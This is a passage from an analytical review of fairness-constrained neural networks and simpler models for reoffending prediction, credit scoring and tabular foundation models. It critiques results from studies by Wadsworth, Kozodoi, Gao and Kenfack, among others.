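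Most of the studies also did not compare constrained networks with group-specific thresholds, the comparison that would matter most to a hospital. If a constrained network closes a gap mainly by shifting one group's scores, the thresholds could do the same without retraining, and a hospital could reset them with local data when it adopts the model. Zhang and colleagues left such adjustments for future work, and neither the *MEDFAIR* benchmark nor the study of new hospitals included them. The thresholds require knowing each patient's group, and hospitals nearly always know age and sex. Race would be harder, since the Stanford records lacked it for 12% of the patients in the cardiovascular study.

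## What have they achieved in credit and criminal justice, and was a network needed?

Neural networks in medicine often work with images or long patient histories, while courts and lenders usually have a table with at most a few dozen columns, such as age, income and previous convictions. On such tables, a simpler model may predict as well as a network, so a comparison of the two should include both accuracy and the size of the separation gap.

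### Predicting reoffending

Wadsworth, Vera and Piech (2018), in *Achieving Fairness through Adversarial Learning*, trained a network with two hidden layers of 256 units on the COMPAS records of 8,230 Black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida. They also trained a version against an adversary that predicted each defendant's race from the score, as in the medical studies. The table gives results for 2,213 other defendants, with COMPAS itself for comparison.

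| | COMPAS | Network | Network with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in false positive rate | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Gap in false negative rate | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| Gap in selection rate | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| AUC | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Accuracy | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The adversary nearly closed both error-rate gaps and lowered AUC by only 0.02. The sampling error of each gap is about 0.03, so the true gaps could be 0.05 or more, but that would still be a large improvement.

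It is surprising that this worked, because the adversary did not see the true outcomes. Wadsworth and colleagues also built an adversary that did, which is the version that aims at separation, but they reported the one that aims at independence. The two goals happen to be close together on these data. If separation holds exactly, the gap in selection rates equals

(difference in base rates) × (TPR − FPR).

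The base rates in the COMPAS data differ by about 0.12, and a classifier with 70% accuracy has a true positive rate roughly 0.4 above its false positive rate. Selection rates would therefore differ by only about 0.05 under exact separation. The same adversary would be a poor choice where base rates differ more and predictions are more accurate.

Wadsworth and colleagues compare their accuracy of 0.70 with 0.65 or 0.66 for earlier fairness methods. But the earlier researchers used different selections of defendants, and some selections are easier to predict than others. Wadsworth and colleagues also did not train a logistic regression on the same records, so their experiment doesn't show whether the hidden layers helped.

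### Two features do almost as well

Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, found that a linear classifier with two features is nearly equivalent to COMPAS. The features are age and the total number of previous convictions, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?*, which also reports 66.6% accuracy for a logistic regression with seven features and 65.4% for COMPAS. A later replication, *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, reported 65% accuracy for COMPAS and 68% for its own logistic regression.

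Northpointe (now equivant), in its *Official Response to Science Advances*, disputed Dressel and Farid's statement that COMPAS uses 137 inputs to predict risk. If the company is right, COMPAS is simpler than they thought, which does little to strengthen the case for complicated models. The company also objected that the study had no independent validation sample. This objection matters more, because a model fitted to one county's records may do worse in another.

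The two-feature model also had almost the same racial bias as COMPAS, so using a simpler model does not by itself achieve separation. The result suggests that, beyond age and criminal history, the records contain little information about who will reoffend.

A flexible model can't predict more accurately than the features allow. Suppose the features divide defendants into four equally large types, whose probabilities of reoffending are 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7. The best possible classifier predicts that the last two types will reoffend and is right (0.7 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.7)/4 = 65% of the time. Adding layers to a network can't improve on that. A logistic regression that estimates the probabilities as 0.35, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.65 gets all four wrong, but it makes the same predictions about who will reoffend and is therefore just as accurate.

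A network gains accuracy only where the linear model puts people on the wrong side of the threshold. This could happen if, say, a long record signalled high risk in young defendants but not in older ones. A modeller can often add such an interaction to a logistic regression by hand. A network can also fit noise more easily, and there is a lot of noise when the features are this weak.

### Profit and separation in lending

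Lenders can harm applicants both by wrongly rejecting them and by wrongly approving them. Someone who would have repaid loses an opportunity if rejected, while someone who gets a loan they can't repay ends up in debt and finds it harder to borrow again. Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann (2021), in *Fairness in Credit Scoring*, therefore prefer separation to independence, which could lead a lender to approve more people who will default in one group than in the other.

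They tested eight fairness methods on seven loan datasets, using age under 25 as the protected attribute. One method was an adversarial network that receives the true outcome as an input, and another was the independence penalty that Kamishima and colleagues designed for logistic regression. On average, the adversarial network reduced profit by 13.9% and improved separation by 3.0%. Kamishima's penalty did better on both measures, reducing profit by 4.3% and improving separation by 9.4%.

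The results for individual datasets are less clear. Each cell below gives the profit in cents per euro lent, followed by the separation measure, where lower is better. The column for ordinary training averages the results of logistic regression, a neural network, random forests and boosted trees.

| Dataset | Applicants | Ordinary training | Adversarial network | Kamishima's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
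| German Credit | 1,000 | 4.9; 0.20 | 5.0; 0.19 | 4.6; 0.21 |
| Bene | 3,123 | 6.6; 0.27 | 6.7; 0.25 | 7.0; 0.23 |
| Taiwan | 23,531 | 6.4; 0.09 | 8.9; 0.23 | 8.8; 0.09 |
| UK | 30,000 | 1.8; 0.21 | 1.8; 0.16 | 1.9; 0.24 |
| PAKDD | 50,000 | 1.4; 0.41 | 0.8; 0.17 | 1.3; 0.25 |
| GMSC | 150,000 | 4.1; 0.14 | 4.4; 0.05 | 4.4; 0.14 |
| Home Credit | 307,511 | 3.7; 0.24 | 3.7; 0.25 | 3.7; 0.14 |

Profit was at least as high with the adversarial network as with ordinary training on every dataset except PAKDD. The seven percentage changes in profit average about +1%, which is hard to reconcile with the reported average of −13.9%. Perhaps individual runs with profit close to zero weigh heavily in the published figure. The network's effect on separation ranged from a large improvement on GMSC to a much wider gap on Taiwan.

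The experiment was also a weak test of the adversary, because Kozodoi and colleagues chose every method's settings to maximise profit and tried no adversary weight above 0.1, a tenth of the weight that Wadsworth and colleagues used.

Another problem with their separation measure is that differences in opposite directions cancel. The measure adds the difference between the groups' false positive rates to the difference between their true positive rates, then halves the absolute value of the sum. Suppose a lender approves 80% of the older applicants who would repay and 30% of those who would default, but 70% and 40% of the corresponding younger applicants. Both rates differ by 10 percentage points, yet the measure is zero. It mostly reflects whether one group gets more approvals overall, which may be why its correlation with the independence measure was as high as 0.95.

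Kozodoi and colleagues conclude that a lender can bring the measure below 0.2 for less than one cent per euro lent, or about 5% of profit, but that reducing it to zero costs over 35% of profit. Those figures come from the runs that did best on the test data, and a lender could not have known in advance which runs those would be. A limit of 0.2 is also lenient, since ordinary training met it on average on three of the datasets.

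The profits are better for comparing methods than for predicting a lender's earnings. Using the paper's figures, a good loan earns 26.6 cents per euro and a default loses 27.5 cents on average. In the GMSC data 7% of borrowers default, so lending to everyone would earn about 23 cents per euro, several times what any of the models earned.

Hardt and colleagues' method of adjusting predictions after training did worst, reducing profit by 60% and making separation 11% worse. This seems to contradict Cruz and Hardt's findings, but the implementation probably adjusted yes-or-no predictions instead of scores, which discards most of the ranking. The AUC on Home Credit fell from 0.74 to 0.62, far more than one would expect from a change of thresholds.

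More recently, Troxell and colleagues tested the fairness layer described earlier in a network trained on real small-business loans. The layer required nearly equal mean scores for rural and non-rural businesses, and for new and established ones, so the study tested independence. Over 25 random splits of the data, a network with a heavy penalty instead of the layer gave every business the same prediction, and its AUC was about 45% lower. *An Experimental Study on Fairness-aware Machine Learning for Credit Scoring Problems* (2024) reports a similar result for a network trained on features designed to hide the applicant's sex. That network had a perfect score for equalised odds, but its balanced accuracy was 0.5, the same as approving everybody.

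### What small public datasets can show

Many papers on fair networks rely on the German Credit and COMPAS datasets because both are public and easy to use. *FairNeuron* (Gao, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) is a typical example. Its method searches a trained network for paths that few training examples activate. It treats those examples as the source of the unfairness and retrains on them with dropout, which switches off random units so that the network has to use a wider range of features.

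With Gao and colleagues' method, the gap in true positive rates between men and women on German Credit fell from 0.142 to 0.112, and accuracy rose from 73.4% to 74.4%. They had 600 records, 120 of them for testing, and acknowledge that the method is not fully functional with so few. If a third of the test applicants are women and 30% of applicants are positives, the women's true positive rate depends on about 12 people, so one person can change it by eight percentage points. Measuring accuracy to within one point would take about 7,500 test applicants. Averaging over ten runs does little to make up for the small sample, because every run draws on the same 600 records.

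In the same table, an older adversarial method has a gap of exactly zero and an accuracy of 71%. About 70% of the applicants in German Credit repay their loans, so this network probably predicted repayment for everyone.

The COMPAS results have a different problem. Gao and colleagues report that accuracy rose from 62% to 80% as the gap in true positive rates fell from 0.095 to 0.058. The other studies of these data report accuracies of 65–70%, so the network's initial accuracy was below that of a two-feature linear model and its final accuracy was well above that of any model in those studies. It is also unclear what the baseline was, because its figures are identical to those the paper gives elsewhere for training with dropout on all the examples, while ordinary training has an accuracy of 57.5% and a gap of 0.683.

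An 18-point gain more likely reflects how Gao and colleagues prepared the data or defined the outcome. For instance, they describe the network's output as a recidivism score, and a network that learned to reproduce COMPAS's scores could easily reach 80%. Their result on Adult, which has 32,561 records, is more believable. The gap fell from 0.102 to 0.031 on that dataset, and accuracy fell by less than one point.

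COMPAS is large enough to show a gap of 0.2 between two racial groups, but too small to rank methods that differ by one or two points. It covers a single county, and researchers have filtered it differently, with samples ranging from 5,278 to over 10,000 people. More records from the same source would reduce sampling error but would not correct a wrong outcome.

### When the records are biased

Separation compares predictions with recorded outcomes. In *FairReweighing*, Xi and Yu (2025) pursue separation on the explicit assumption that the labels are accurate and fair, and leave it to domain experts to decide whether they are. In a Carnegie Mellon University statistics exercise on the COMPAS violence data, the outcome is a later arrest, not necessarily a conviction. Some people commit crimes without being arrested, and others are arrested for crimes they did not commit.

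Suppose two groups each have 1,000 people, of whom 400 reoffend. The police catch all the reoffenders in group A but only a random half of those in group B, perhaps because they patrol group A's neighbourhoods more heavily.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 400 | 400 |
| Recorded reoffenders | 400 | 200 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 300 | 300 |
| People flagged who do not reoffend | 150 | 50 |
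| Recorded true positive rate | 300/400 = 0.75 | 150/200 = 0.75 |
| Recorded false positive rate | 150/600 = 0.25 | 200/800 = 0.25 |
| Actual false positive rate | 150/600 = 0.25 | 50/600 = 0.08 |

Separation holds exactly in the records, but people in group A who did not reoffend were actually three times as likely to be flagged as those in group B. The records don't show this difference because 150 of the 200 people recorded as false positives in group B did reoffend but were never caught.

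The opposite mistake is also possible. If the classifier flagged 150 of the law-abiding people in group B as well, its actual error rates would be equal. But the recorded false positive rate for group B would be 300/800 = 0.375, so a constraint would push the network away from a classifier that is already fair.

The true positive rate is unaffected in this example because the police miss reoffenders at random. Equal opportunity for true positives is therefore less sensitive to random under-recording than full separation is. If the chance of arrest depends on one of the model's inputs, such as a person's address, the true positive rate is distorted too. A flexible model does not correct this distortion and may make it worse, because with enough data it learns to predict more precisely who gets arrested.

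In response, Wadsworth and colleagues question whether predictions should differ by race at all. They argue that Black people are more likely to be jailed for the same conduct, so harsher predictions would punish them for other people's bias. In the example, an independence constraint would expose the problem, since the classifier flags 450 people in group A and 350 in group B even though equal numbers reoffend. But this works only because we know the true rates are equal, and in practice nobody knows the true rates. Previous convictions, the most useful feature along with age, may carry the same bias as the outcome.

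Loan records are incomplete in another way, because a lender finds out who defaults only among the people it accepts. Kozodoi and colleagues cite an argument that models trained on past borrowers overestimate the creditworthiness of some groups. A new model could have equal error rates among those borrowers but quite unequal ones among applicants whom the old model would have rejected. No constraint on the existing data would detect the difference.

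### Foundation models for tables

The strongest recent argument for large networks on tabular data comes from tabular foundation models, such as TabPFN and TabICL. Developers train each network once, on a huge number of mostly synthetic tables. A user then supplies labelled records together with the new cases, and the network makes predictions without further training. A bank using such a model therefore has no training step at which to add its own fairness constraint.

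*Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues, 2026) puts the fairness objective into the original training instead. Its model, FairTFM, treats a random column of each synthetic table as the protected attribute, and an adversary is trained to predict that attribute from the network's internal features. The adversary does not receive the person's outcome as an input, so here too the objective is closer to independence than to separation.

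The model comparison used 120 tasks built from US census data and 12 others, including Adult, COMPAS and German Credit. The separation gap is the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates, averaged over tasks.

| Model | Census accuracy | Census gap | Other accuracy | Other gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.728 | 0.134 | 0.784 | 0.115 |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 0.744 | 0.144 | 0.780 | 0.099 |
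| TabPFN | 0.770 | 0.145 | 0.793 | 0.106 |
| TabICL | 0.771 | 0.140 | 0.796 | 0.097 |
| FairTFM, adversary weight 0.7 | 0.729 | 0.098 | 0.752 | 0.056 |
| FairTFM, adversary weight 25 | 0.688 | 0.072 | 0.708 | 0.015 |

On the census tasks, the ordinary foundation models were about four points more accurate than logistic regression, with roughly the same separation gap. That is a real advantage for flexible models, though default settings may have reduced logistic regression's accuracy. On the 12 other tasks, the foundation models were only about one point more accurate.

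A simple lottery could probably match FairTFM's smaller gaps at similar accuracy. It would keep TabICL's prediction for a random 70% of people and give the other 30% whichever outcome is more common. This would cut the census gap from 0.140 to 0.098, the same as FairTFM's, and would match FairTFM's accuracy of 0.729 if the more common outcome accounts for 63% of people on average. On the other tasks that share would need to be 69%, and it is 76% in Adult and 70% in German Credit. FairTFM doesn't clearly beat the lottery, so its adversary doesn't seem to have helped much, at least in accuracy. FairTFM may still rank people better, since its AUC on the 12 tasks was 0.803 at the lower weight, equal to that of logistic regression.

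Kenfack and colleagues also trained XGBoost with the reductions method on the 12 tasks. Under a separation constraint, the gap stayed between 0.083 and 0.090 whether the permitted gap was 0.01 or 0.9, and accuracy hardly changed. Boosted trees can fit their training data closely, so the constraint may have had little to correct on that data, as in an overparameterised network. For predicting income in Alabama, FairTFM matched or beat constrained logistic regression and tree models on separation between men and women, but did worse than them when the groups were defined by age.

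A lender or a court would need to know the models' accuracy at the same separation gap, which none of these averages gives. Other recent work addresses related questions. *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) compares fairness methods applied to several foundation models and finds that TabPFN generally offers the best balance of fairness and accuracy. *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens* (2026) compares TabPFN with traditional models, but without any fairness intervention.

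It would not be hard to adjust the thresholds of logistic regression, boosted trees and a foundation model to the same gap, as Cruz and Hardt did, and compare their accuracy. Until someone does this on large loan datasets, the four-point lead on census data is a good reason for a lender to try a flexible model, but not to build the constraint into its training. The case for a network is weaker still for predicting reoffending from records like those in Broward County, because a logistic regression with a handful of features comes within a few points of the best credible results.
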